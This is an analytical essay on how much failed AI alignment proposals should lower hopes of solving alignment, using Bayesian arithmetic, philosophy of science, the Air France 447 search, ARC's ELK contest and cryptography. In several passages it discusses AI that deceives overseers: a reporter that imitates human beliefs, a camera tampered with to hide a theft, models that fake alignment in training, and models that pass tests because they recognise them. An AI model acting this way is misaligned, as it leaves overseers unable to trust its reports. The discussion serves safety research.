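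The hope that every failure brings success closer is justified when there is a fixed list of places to look and each failure crosses one off. Alignment researchers have no such list. They invent proposals as they go and may never run out, so it is more natural to assume that each new proposal has the same chance of working as the one before.

### Twenty failed proposals

Let *p* be the prior probability that proposals of this kind can solve the problem at all. If they can, let the hit rate, *q*, be the chance that a single proposal works. Suppose *p* is 0.8, *q* is 5% and twenty proposals have failed.

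Now picture 1,000 problems like this one. In 200 of them, no proposal of this kind can work, so all twenty fail. In the other 800, each proposal has a 95% chance of failing, and the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. That gives about 287 problems which are solvable but have still produced twenty failures in a row. Altogether, 487 of the 1,000 problems have a record like that, and 287 of those, or 59%, are solvable. In general, after *n* failures:

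P(solvable | n failures) = p(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> / [p(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> + 1 − p]

With the same prior and the same twenty failures, the answer depends heavily on the hit rate.

| Hit rate | Solvable, after 20 failures | A success in 20 tries, before any failure | A success in the next 20 tries, after 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

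At a hit rate of 1%, twenty failures have little effect on the odds of a solution, because a researcher would expect them even if the problem were solvable. At a hit rate of 20%, they cut the odds by about 99%. The odds halve after about 69 failures if the hit rate is 1%, about 14 if it is 5%, and about three if it is 20%.

The record should therefore lower optimists' hopes more than pessimists'. Someone who thought twenty years ago that each good idea had a one in five chance of working should have nearly given up hope by now, while someone who always put the chance at one in a hundred has learned very little from the failures and needs other reasons for pessimism. When Christiano dismissed MIRI's failure to solve corrigibility as weak evidence, he was in effect saying that MIRI's success rate was low.

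The seven proposals from the previous section are weak evidence for pessimism on their own. Even if all seven count as independent failures, they lower a prior of 0.8 only to 0.79, 0.74 or 0.46, depending on which of the three hit rates is right.

The prior also matters. With a hit rate of 5%, twenty failures take someone who started at 0.99 down to 0.97, and someone who started at 0.5 down to 0.26. Both have correctly cut their odds by the same factor, so they still disagree as much as before when measured by the ratio of their odds.

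"Solvable" here means solvable by the kind of proposal already being tried. The 200 hopeless problems in the example include some that nobody could ever solve and others that could be solved by an approach nobody has thought of yet. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, so a run of failures, however long, supports at most the conclusion that proposals of this kind don't work.

### Solvable, but not soon

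For people who expect dangerous systems to arrive within a few years, the last column of the table matters most. At a hit rate of 1%, the problem is still probably solvable after twenty failures, but the chance that any of the next twenty proposals solves it is only 14%. Researchers would need to try more than a hundred further proposals to have an even chance of success.

With the low hit rate, the failures barely change the chance of a success in the next twenty tries, which was 15% before any proposal had been tried and is 14% now. Anyone who believes in a low hit rate should have expected a long wait from the start. With a hit rate of 20%, the failures lower that chance from 79% to 4%.

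With a prior of 0.8, 38% is also about the highest value the last column can reach. A hit rate much below 5% makes success in the next twenty tries unlikely, and with a much higher one, the past twenty failures mean the problem probably can't be solved this way. Uncertainty about the hit rate doesn't raise this limit, because the result is then a weighted average of figures that are all 38% or lower. So a fairly optimistic person who accepts that twenty independent proposals have failed should think the next twenty will probably fail too.

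A run of twenty failed proposals supports the claim that nobody will solve alignment in time, but it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. The inference assumes that the next twenty proposals will be no better than the last twenty, which would be wrong if researchers had much better tools or far more money. The odds also depend on how many proposals researchers can test before the deadline. If they have time for two hundred, and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

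### If nobody knows the hit rate

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a way of coping with an unknown hit rate, which was to treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If *n* attempts have all failed, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* is then:

m / (n + m + 1)

To see why, imagine dropping points at random on a ruler. The first point marks the unknown success rate. Each later point is an attempt, which succeeds if it lands below the mark. Twenty failures in a row mean that the mark is the lowest of 21 points, which happens one time in 21. Forty in a row mean that it is the lowest of 41, which happens one time in 41. So of the cases that begin with twenty failures, 21 in 41 have twenty more. The other 20 in 41, or about 49%, have at least one success in the next twenty attempts.

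After twenty failures, Laplace's rule gives the next proposal a 1/22 chance of success, or about 5%, and the chance of at least one success in the next hundred is 83%. This encouraging figure depends on the rule's starting assumption that the success rate is above zero, which means researchers are bound to succeed if they keep trying for long enough. Someone who makes that assumption could not be persuaded by any run of failures that the problem was unsolvable.

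Initially assuming a 20% chance that no proposal of this kind can work fixes the fault, but the results are much worse. Twenty failures then lower the probability that the problem is solvable from 80% to 16%, and the chance of a success in the next twenty tries is 8%. The drop is so large because Laplace's assumption treats a hit rate of 90% as just as plausible as one of 1%, and twenty failures would be very unlikely if the hit rate were high.

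Few people who know research would expect high hit rates. If the hit rate could be anything up to 10%, the same twenty failures leave a 0.63 probability that the problem is solvable and a 27% chance of a success in the next twenty tries. Someone who claims ignorance about the hit rate therefore still has to judge which rates are plausible. The failures rule out high rates, but they don't show how plausible those rates were beforehand.

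### The No Alternatives Argument

Philosophers of science have studied an argument similar to the one from failed proposals. Some physicists trust string theory, which nobody can yet test directly, partly because years of searching have turned up no good alternative. Sceptics reply that the failed search is evidence about physicists, not about the universe. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* that a failed search for rivals can count in a theory's favour.

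Their model has four variables:

- T is whether the theory agrees with all past and future observations.
- F is whether scientists have failed to find an alternative, despite looking hard.
- Y is the number of alternatives that exist, including any that nobody has thought of.
- D is the difficulty of finding one. It covers the problem itself, the cleverness of the scientists, and the mathematics, computers and experiments available to them.

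They then make five assumptions:

1. Once you know how many alternatives exist, hearing that nobody has found one tells you nothing more about the theory.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives to find never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be right.
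5. For at least two possible values of Y, the smaller one makes the theory more likely and, at some level of difficulty, also makes a failed search more likely.

They use these assumptions to prove that P(T | F) is greater than P(T). A failed search for alternatives makes it more likely that few exist, and the fewer there are, the more likely the scientists' theory is to be right. The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain.

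To apply this to alignment, let Y be the number of methods that would work, and replace the theory with the claim that no such method exists. Researchers have looked for a working method and haven't found one. By the same reasoning, this is at least some evidence that Y is small, and that it is zero, so an optimist can't dismiss the record as irrelevant.

Two of the assumptions have drawn objections. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, disputes the fourth, that a theory becomes more probable when it has fewer rivals. Van Basshuysen argues that this would be true if scientists picked at random from all possible theories, but they choose their theories for reasons. Van Basshuysen concludes that the proof will persuade only people who already accept this kind of evidence.

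Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample in which ten rival hypotheses each have a 10% probability and five of them imply some background belief. If scientists rule out one of those five, the background belief becomes less likely. He argues that this should pull the other four slightly below 10%, even though they have one fewer rival. This seems to count the same evidence twice. Dividing the rejected hypothesis's 10% equally among the remaining nine already lowers the probability of the background belief from 50% to 44%, so there is no reason to lower it again.

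The objection to the fourth assumption doesn't apply to alignment. A physicist has to explain why the number of rival theories bears on whether one of them is true. In alignment the link holds by definition, because the claim that no working method exists means that Y is zero.

The second assumption looks more doubtful for alignment, because a problem with very few solutions may also be one that today's researchers are badly equipped to solve. However, *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg 2014) proves a more general version of the theorem that doesn't need this assumption.

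### Too hard for whom?

Dawid and colleagues raise the most important objection themselves. A failed search makes it more likely that there is nothing to find, but also that the search was too difficult. They warn that a failed search may do more to confirm that the problem is "too complicated for our current science" than to confirm the theory. Which effect is larger depends on a person's starting probabilities and on how they measure confirmation, so no general proof can settle it.

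Suppose the prior probability that alignment is solvable is still 0.8, but the hit rate for proposals is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. Suppose also that twenty proposals then fail.

| Possibility | Before | After 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable, and within reach of today's researchers (hit rate 20%) | 40% | 0.9% |
| Solvable, but very hard for them (hit rate 1%) | 40% | 61.5% |
| Not solvable by proposals of this kind | 20% | 37.6% |

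The failures leave almost no probability that the problem is easy to solve. More than half of the lost probability goes to "very hard", and the rest goes to "not solvable". Twenty failures are certain if the problem isn't solvable and 82% likely if the hit rate is 1%, so they favour "not solvable" over "very hard" by only about 1.2 to 1. Which of these two a person finds more likely therefore depends mainly on what they thought before looking at the record.

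This is a serious weakness in the argument if the question is whether alignment is possible. It matters less if the question is whether today's researchers will achieve it in the next few years, because both remaining possibilities make that less likely.

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, points out that proving the argument provides some confirmation doesn't show that it provides a worthwhile amount, and thinks it can't do what Dawid wants. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field.

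A failure to find something is stronger evidence when the people searching have succeeded before. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) argues that the failure to find a rival to a theory can't be shown to support it much without other evidence, such as how well similar reasoning has worked in the past. If a group of physicists has repeatedly produced theories that later passed their tests, its failure to find a rival to the latest one is some evidence for that theory.

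The equivalent for alignment would be a group with a history of finding methods whenever they existed. Researchers have had some successes with present systems, such as training on human feedback, but none with systems whose work people can't check. Without that history, it is very hard to say how much their failures should lower the odds of success.

### Twenty proposals, four ideas

So far each proposal has counted as a separate attempt. But real proposals borrow from one another, and those that share an idea, such as relying on human raters, can all fail for the same reason.

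Suppose the twenty proposals rest on only four ideas, and that proposals with the same idea succeed or fail together. The effective number of attempts, meaning the number of independent tries that would give the same evidence, is then four. Counting four attempts instead of twenty removes most of the pessimism that the failures seemed to justify. At a hit rate of 5%, the probability that the problem is solvable after the failures is 0.77 rather than 0.59. At 20%, it is 0.62 rather than 0.04.

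This gain may not make the next twenty proposals more likely to succeed, because they will probably overlap as well. If they rest on four new ideas and the hit rate is 5%, the chance that at least one works is 14%, compared with 38% for independent proposals. At that hit rate, overlap makes the problem more likely to be solvable but lowers the chance that the next batch will solve it. At a hit rate of 20%, overlap raises both chances, and the chance of a success in the next batch rises from 4% to 37%. If the next twenty reuse the four old ideas, all of them will fail.

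Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked at how much real techniques overlap. They studied a slightly different problem, which is how to layer several safety techniques so that one catches what another misses. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail only once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the system fails 10% of the time, just as it would with one technique.

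Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Three techniques shared almost all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. They share these weaknesses partly because all three fit easily into the way companies already build models. The failure of all three would therefore be barely stronger evidence for pessimism than the failure of one.

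The seven techniques don't share all their weaknesses. Debate has some protection against models that pretend to be aligned, but it could fail when judging an answer is as hard as producing it. A method of reading and editing a model's internal states still works in that case, but it has little protection against models that pretend. Six of the seven, however, could fail if good behaviour in training carried over badly to new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai call these judgements exploratory, and they are based on reasoning rather than experiments.

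In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI, the lead author of the corrigibility paper, made a stronger claim about shared weaknesses. He reviewed the plans of several well-known researchers and argued that most of them missed the same hard part of the problem. Soares expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but that its good behaviour won't carry over in the same way.

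One group, for example, was teaching image classifiers to ask a person for help when a picture was ambiguous. Soares thought this was worth doing, but he didn't see how it would help anyone point a far more capable system at a goal of their choosing. He had a similar reply to people who hoped AI companies would agree to slow down. He doubted they would agree, and thought that even if they did, somebody would still have to solve the technical problem.

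Soares described alignment as a problem of normal difficulty that very few people were working on directly, and he was clear that he wasn't counting failures. He said he might start to feel hopeful if there were about a hundred largely unrelated lines of research aimed at the hard part, even if he doubted each one individually. The same arithmetic applies here: if a hundred independent attempts each have a 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

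If Soares is right, the number of failed plans provides almost no evidence, because twenty plans that all ignored the same obstacle are about as informative as one. His diagnosis is far more useful, because it implies that any future plan that ignores the obstacle will fail too, however many plans have failed before. It also identifies exceptions. Soares named several lines of research that he thought were aimed at the obstacle, including some attempts to understand what goes on inside AI systems.

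A pessimist who explains twenty failures by a single flaw can't also count them as twenty independent failures. That explanation is also risky because it makes the case for pessimism depend on one judgement. If Soares is wrong about what the hard part is, he may be wrong about all the plans he rejected for missing it, and critics do sometimes misjudge proposals. Whether he is right is a technical question about how training works, and the list of failed plans provides little evidence about that.

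### The search for Air France flight 447

The search for Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when people misjudge the hit rate. The plane disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Investigators knew from its last messages that it must have come down within 40 nautical miles of its last known position, but they took almost two years to find the wreck.

*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes four failures. For nearly six days, aircraft and ships found no debris on the surface. Two ships then listened for the flight recorders' underwater beacons for 31 days, until the batteries were due to run out, and heard nothing. A sonar search that August covered an area the ships had missed and also found nothing. In the spring of 2010, search teams tried a rectangle that experts on ocean currents had given a 95% chance of containing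 the wreck, but the wreck wasn't there.

The French investigators then asked Stone and colleagues to work out where to look next. The team mapped the probability that the wreck lay in each place and lowered it for places already searched, using the same rule as for the failed proposals. The hit rate here was the chance that a search of the right place would have found the wreck.

The team assumed that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that a ship passing close enough had a 90% chance of hearing a working one. The chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons would have been 92% if they survived or broke independently, and 72% if they were so close together that either both survived or both broke. The team settled on 77%. They had capped the sensors' chance of detection at 90% because experience showed that estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators'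 opinions tended to be too optimistic.

Even this was too generous. Each time a ship passed close enough to a spot, the team multiplied the chance of a miss there by 0.23, so two passes reduced it to about 5%. But a second pass can't help if the beacons aren't working. If there was a 20% chance that both had broken, the chance of a miss would never fall below 20%, however many passes the ships made. Treating the passes as separate attempts is the same mistake as counting five versions of one alignment idea as five separate ideas.

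The team had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. It gave a high probability to an area near the centre of the circle, which the ships had already covered. The investigators started the 2011 search there and found the wreck within a week. They later recovered one of the beacons, connected it to a fully charged battery and got no signal.

In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, Welsh (2014) observes that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area because ships had already covered it. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, Stone (2014) says the team should have estimated the wreck's location and whether the beacons worked in a single calculation. Each day without a signal would then have lowered both the probability that the wreck was in the area searched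 and the probability that the beacons were working.

Each failed alignment proposal should likewise lower a person's confidence both that a solution exists and that present researchers would have found it by now if it did. Someone who starts out sure that good researchers would have found any existing solution will treat the failures only as evidence that there is none, just as the searchers might have ruled out the stretch of ocean where the aircraft lay.

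## Which proposals enter the record, and how reliable is the verdict that they failed?

The Air France investigators knew where every ship had been, but nobody keeps a comparable record of alignment proposals. Anyone who counts twenty failures is therefore relying on other people's decisions about what to publish, what to criticise and what to call a failure.

A proposal has to pass four filters before it can appear in the record as a success. Its inventor has to publish it, somebody has to examine it critically, and somebody has to judge that the criticism isn't fatal. If the method works, people also have to keep thinking of it as alignment work. Each filter can hide failures or successes, making the record look too good or too bad.

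### Ideas that nobody publishes

Researchers rarely write up an idea that they tried for a month and dropped, so the published record leaves out many failures. If the prior probability that the problem is solvable is 0.8, and each proposal has a 5% chance of working if it is, twenty known failures lower the probability to 0.59. If another twenty attempts failed but went unpublished, the correct figure is 0.34.

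Yudkowsky thinks that researchers' choice of problems adds to the distortion. He writes in an essay for MIRI that almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can "appear to succeed" and publish a paper saying so. A researcher who picks a harder problem will probably fail and then have more trouble getting funding. If he is right, the record overrepresents small successes and includes too few attempts at the hard part of alignment.

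Fear of ridicule may keep better ideas out of the record. In the comments on Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, several people complained that Yudkowsky's harsh treatment of other people's plans had taught readers not to share their ideas. One argued that people who disagreed with him had to meet a much higher standard to be heard. When a researcher mentioned a private list of disagreements, Yudkowsky asked why it was private and urged anyone who thought they had a solution to speak up. Another commenter guessed that the usual reasons for not publishing, such as feeling like a beginner, mattered more than fear.

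The record loses little if people hold back only their weakest ideas, but the commenters were mostly describing people who reject Yudkowsky's assumptions. Those people's ideas are less likely to share a flaw with the plans he has already criticised, so the failure of those plans is weak evidence about the ideas they kept private.

### Proposals that nobody criticises

Many published proposals never get a verdict because no critic reads them closely. Precise proposals are easier to attack than vague ones, so they are more likely to end up on a list of failures. Soares and colleagues could find the faults in utility indifference because they had a formula to work with, which a proposal like "teach the machine to be kind" would not have given them.

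The direction of the bias depends on how a reader counts proposals that nobody has examined. Leaving them out overstates the failure rate, since critics mostly write when they have found something wrong. Counting them all as if they had not failed understates it, because a method with no known flaws may have had no serious readers.

### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) largely removed these two filters for one problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In January and February 2022 it offered prizes for ideas about ELK and reviewed the submissions.

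ELK is the problem of getting a model to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answer. ARC's technical report uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each action it could take, and people prefer the actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a thief could put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI's internal model of the vault might register the theft even though the camera's picture stays the same. People want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there and be able to rely on the answer.

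A developer could train a second program, a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions about it. People would mark its answers in cases where they knew the truth. But two different reporters would get full marks. A direct translator reads the diamond's location from the AI's own model. A human simulator answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video misleads people, and in those cases people can't mark the answers correctly.

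ARC looks for a better training method through a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a situation where it would produce the human simulator. The builder then has to change the method or drop it. For example, the builder might penalise slow reporters, hoping that imitating a person takes longer than looking up the answer. The breaker can reply that the AI's model may be enormous, with information about the diamond scattered through much of it, while a person's reasoning about a short video may be quick to imitate. In that case the penalty favours the simulator.

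ARC's contest rules, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, list nine awkward features of this kind. One is that after somebody has tampered with the camera, later actions might never reveal the tampering, because everything people can observe has become a convincing simulation. An entry had to work even if all nine features held at once, or explain why some of them were impossible or couldn't occur together. An entry could win a prize without solving ELK. ARC promised $5,000 for any entry that forced the breaker to come up with something new, and $50,000 for an idea ARC hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

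ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 distinct proposals and eight of them shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and ELK remained an open problem.

The contest could add either 197 failures to the record, because no entry solved ELK, or 32 successes, because 32 entries did what the contest asked. Counting 197 failures would also exaggerate how much work went into the problem. One entrant reported writing a proposal in an hour after about five hours of reading, and another spent 20 to 30 hours in total. Even at 30 hours each, the 197 entries would come to about three years of one person's work, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10,000 person-years spent on alignment.

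The entries weren't all independent. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC's rules let it publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to address. Some entries got only a brief answer. In the LessWrong discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted rough outlines of ideas that ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered, and asked for an explanation.

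### The worst-case standard

Under its worst-case standard, ARC called a method broken if it could describe a single conceivable situation in which the method would produce a model that gave plainly wrong answers to simple questions despite having the information to answer correctly. ARC said only that these situations "may or may not come up in practice", not that they were likely.

A method can fail a worst-case test and still be very useful. Companies have relied for decades on the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, to solve planning problems such as finding the cheapest way to supply shops from warehouses. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of artificial problems on which it takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps for *n* variables, or more than a quadrillion steps for 50 variables. But real planning problems almost never look like that, and the method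 usually solves them quickly.

An ELK method could fail the test in the same harmless way. The penalty on slow reporters goes wrong if the AI's information about the diamond is scattered through an enormous model. If real models keep such facts in one easily found place, the penalty might work, even though ARC's counterexample would still be valid for a kind of model that nobody has built.

Such a severe test is still worth using, because nobody can test a method on a superintelligence yet, and a failure in the first real trial might leave no chance for a second. Christiano explained in a 2021 essay on his research methods that he looks for a plausible story in which an algorithm fails, because he can do that on paper without waiting for experiments. Researchers can discard dozens of weak ideas this way in the time it would take to run one large experiment.

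AI training also differs from warehouse planning because it favours whatever behaviour scores best, whereas nobody chooses delivery routes to slow down the software. ARC's standard advice to the breaker is to imagine that the model has learned to score as well as possible by any available means. If a model could score higher by exploiting a weakness in a method, training may lead it to do so, however unlikely that looked beforehand.

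The contest was lenient in one respect. ARC advised entrants not to worry about cases where the original AI had learned something more complicated than straightforward inference about the world, such as searching for ways to reach a goal. An entry that ARC couldn't break might therefore still have failed on such an AI.

Overall, though, the worst-case standard makes the record look too bad. When a method is rejected under this standard, the rejection shows that it would fail if the AI had certain features. A list that records the method simply as "failed" omits that condition, which is the part later researchers could check on real models.

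### How often experts agree

ARC alone judged its contest and awarded the prizes at its own discretion, so other judges might have decided differently. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree about safety research. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for experiments and had ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

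Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then looked only at scores that a researcher had given after discussion and with strong confidence. Researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion agreed with those preferences 68% of the time. Finally, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would match the expert label on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

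Agreement between researchers gives a rough idea of their accuracy. If every pair has a right answer and researchers make their mistakes independently, 77% agreement corresponds to being right 87% of the time, and 53% agreement to being right 62% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy is lower than these figures.

Baig and colleagues also studied recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21% they gave different weights to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. In 17% someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. Rereading a proposal can correct a misreading, but people who disagree about how future AI systems will behave may have to wait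 for those systems to find out who is right.

This is only indirect evidence about the verdicts in the record. Picking the better of two plans for an experiment is a different task from deciding whether a safety method has a fatal flaw, and other people can check a specific counterexample. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, according to a reader's calculation in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*. Well-known proposals have had far more attention than that, but many of the obscure ones in a long list of failures probably haven't.

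If AI models could judge proposals well, researchers could reconsider thousands of old verdicts with little effort. The best model in the August study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the expert labels only 60% of the time. The rest did no better than chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. One reason for the low scores was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points, so small differences between models may be luck.

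The comparison between the models and the researchers is also less fair than it looks, because only the researchers could discuss their judgements. One co-author accepted this in the LessWrong discussion of the study.

### Successes that stop counting

A method that works can also disappear from the record because people stop thinking of it as alignment. Training on human feedback is now so routine in making commercial chatbots that someone listing alignment proposals could easily leave it out. Omitting it and inoculation prompting cuts the list of proposals discussed earlier from seven to five, and raises the share that researchers have refuted or replaced from two in seven to two in five.

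Newer results could follow the same pattern. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). The best methods reduced the failures significantly and largely preserved the models' general ability.

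A pessimist may answer that the failures public benchmarks can measure were never the hard part. Hubinger made a similar distinction before these results came out. The answer becomes misleading if people redefine the hard part after every success, because then no solved problem can ever count.

AI companies have the opposite temptation, to stretch the word "safety" to cover ordinary product improvements. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks are strongly correlated with their general capability. A company can therefore report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model.

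### If critics reject half of all sound proposals

The updating formula can show how much wrong verdicts matter. Take a prior of 0.8, a hit rate of 5% and twenty rejections, and suppose that critics reject every unsound proposal but also, by mistake, half of the sound ones. The chance that a proposal both works and gets through falls from 5% to 2.5%, so a long run of rejections becomes less surprising:

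P(solvable | 20 rejections) = 0.8 × 0.975<sup>20</sup> / (0.8 × 0.975<sup>20</sup> + 0.2) = 0.71

With perfect critics, the posterior probability was 0.59. If the critics reject nine in ten sound proposals, it is 0.78, close to the prior, and if they reject every proposal, it equals the prior because their verdicts provide no information.

Out of 1,000 problems like this, proposals of this kind can solve 800. About 482 of those 800 still produce twenty rejections, as do all 200 of the others, for a total of 682. In 195 of the 682, at least one of the rejected proposals was sound, so a record of twenty rejections has a 29% chance of including a method that works.

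That is a good reason to look at old rejections again, but it doesn't make a solution in the near future more likely. The next twenty proposals have a 45% chance of including a sound one, but only a 28% chance of including a sound one that the critics also accept. The latter figure would be 38% if the critics were always right.

Wrongly rejected proposals and unpublished failures bias the estimate in opposite directions. If inventors have dropped another twenty proposals without publishing them, and were as likely as the critics to reject sound ones, the two errors cancel almost exactly and the probability is 0.59 again. Someone who knows only that the record is biased therefore can't tell which way to correct it.

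### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar inference. Scientific realists take the success of our best theories as a sign that they are at least roughly true. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan answered with a list of once-successful theories that scientists have abandoned, including the theories that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and that heat is a fluid. He claimed that successful past theories whose central objects scientists no longer believe in outnumber those whose objects they still believe in by about six to one. In the pessimistic induction, philosophers infer from such cases that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false too.

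An alignment pessimist can argue in the same way about methods that do well today. Sparse autoencoders, for example, looked promising until a simpler tool beat them. However, everything on Laudan's list had been successful first. The ELK entries were ideas on paper, and critics rejected them on paper, so their failure can't show that success in tests is a poor guide. Historians can also check their verdicts against later theories. They know the phlogiston theory is false because chemists now have a better one, but nobody has a working method for aligning a superintelligence to compare the rejected proposals with.

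Peter Lewis (2001), in *Why the Pessimistic Induction Is a Fallacy*, objected that the pessimistic induction ignores how rare true theories may have been in the past. The same objection applies to safety methods. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 methods work, and that a test passes all 40 along with 48 (5%) of the 960 that don't. More than half of the methods that pass will later fail, even though the test catches 95% of the bad ones. If researchers improve until half of their 1,000 methods work, the same test will pass 500 good methods and 25 bad ones, and fewer than 5% of those that pass will fail. A long history of failures can therefore be consistent with a good test and good prospects.

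*Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, 2004) argues that the realists' argument from success and the anti-realists' argument from failure both depend on what share of theories are true to begin with, which nobody knows. It recommends arguing about particular theories instead of about science as a whole. Alignment has much the same problem, since nobody knows what share of safety proposals are sound. It is usually more useful to ask whether a particular method would still work on a more capable model than to ask how often methods have failed.

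Juha Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, replied that Laudan had not been trying to estimate a proportion. Realists say that truth explains success. Every success of a false theory needs some other explanation, so a few good examples are a problem for realists however many true theories there are. This defence works well against a developer who argues that a model must be aligned because it passed its tests, since a single model that passed because it recognised the test shows that the argument has a gap. But the defence does not support a prediction that the next proposal will fail, which does require a proportion.

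In *The Pessimistic Induction* (2013), Moti Mizrahi complained that the argument rests on hand-picked cases. He took a random sample of 40 theories from reference works and classified about 72% as accepted, 15% as abandoned and the rest as still under debate. His sample may also have been biased, since editors of scientific reference books have good reason to favour theories that scientists still use.

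Lists of failed safety proposals, including the seven discussed here, are hand-picked in the same way. A random sample would be better, but nobody has a complete list to draw it from. The entries to the ELK contest come closest to such a list, because people submitted them before anyone knew which would fail, though the contest covered only one problem and had only one judge. Cryptographers have run open competitions for decades and publish the designs they accept as candidates, so it is much easier to count how many ciphers were later broken.

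## What does cryptography show about fields where most proposals are broken?

Cryptographers design ways to keep information secret or to prove who sent it, and other cryptographers try to break the designs. Both sides publish their work. The record includes a search that succeeded after many people had stopped believing it would, and a competition in which attackers have broken almost half the entries.

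### A program that hides how it works

Suppose you want to give an assistant a program that pays certain bills from your bank account, without revealing the password stored inside it. You would need an obfuscator, a tool that rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can make sense of it. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) traces the idea back at least to 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography.

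In 2001 Boaz Barak, Amit Sahai and five other researchers proved that black-box obfuscation, the strongest form of obfuscation, is impossible. It would require that someone who holds the program learns nothing beyond what they could learn by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation* that the main idea of the proof is that anyone who holds a program's code can feed that code back into the program, which someone who only sees the outputs can't do. Barak and colleagues constructed programs that reveal their secrets when given their own code, however well someone scrambles them.

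Those programs looked nothing like ordinary software, so the proof left room for a weaker goal. The same researchers suggested one, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It concerns pairs of programs that have the same size and running time and always give the same outputs. One might compute (x + y)<sup>2</sup> − (x − y)<sup>2</sup> and the other 4xy, padded to the same length. An obfuscator achieves iO if nobody who sees its output can tell, in a feasible amount of time, which of the two programs went in. Formally, for every efficient test D and every constant c > 0,

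|Pr[D(iO(C<sub>0</sub>)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C<sub>1</sub>)) = 1]| ≤ 1/λ<sup>c</sup>

once λ is large enough. C<sub>0</sub> and C<sub>1</sub> are the two programs, and λ is a number that the user can raise to get more security. The test's advantage over guessing has to shrink faster than one over any fixed power of λ.

This goal can protect secrets even though it doesn't mention them. Suppose that some other program could pay the same bills without exposing the password. If the obfuscated version of your program exposed it, anyone could tell that version apart from the obfuscated version of the other program, so an obfuscator that achieves iO has to hide the password. Researchers later showed that almost every known cryptographic tool could be built from iO, along with several that nobody had known how to build.

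### Seven years of broken candidates

No one proposed a way to achieve iO for twelve years. In 2013, Sahai and five co-authors described a method that splits a program into pieces and scrambles each one using multilinear maps, which allow calculations on hidden numbers and were meant to reveal only whether the final result is zero. Dozens of papers followed. Within a few years, other researchers showed that the maps leaked information, and they went on to break further candidates.

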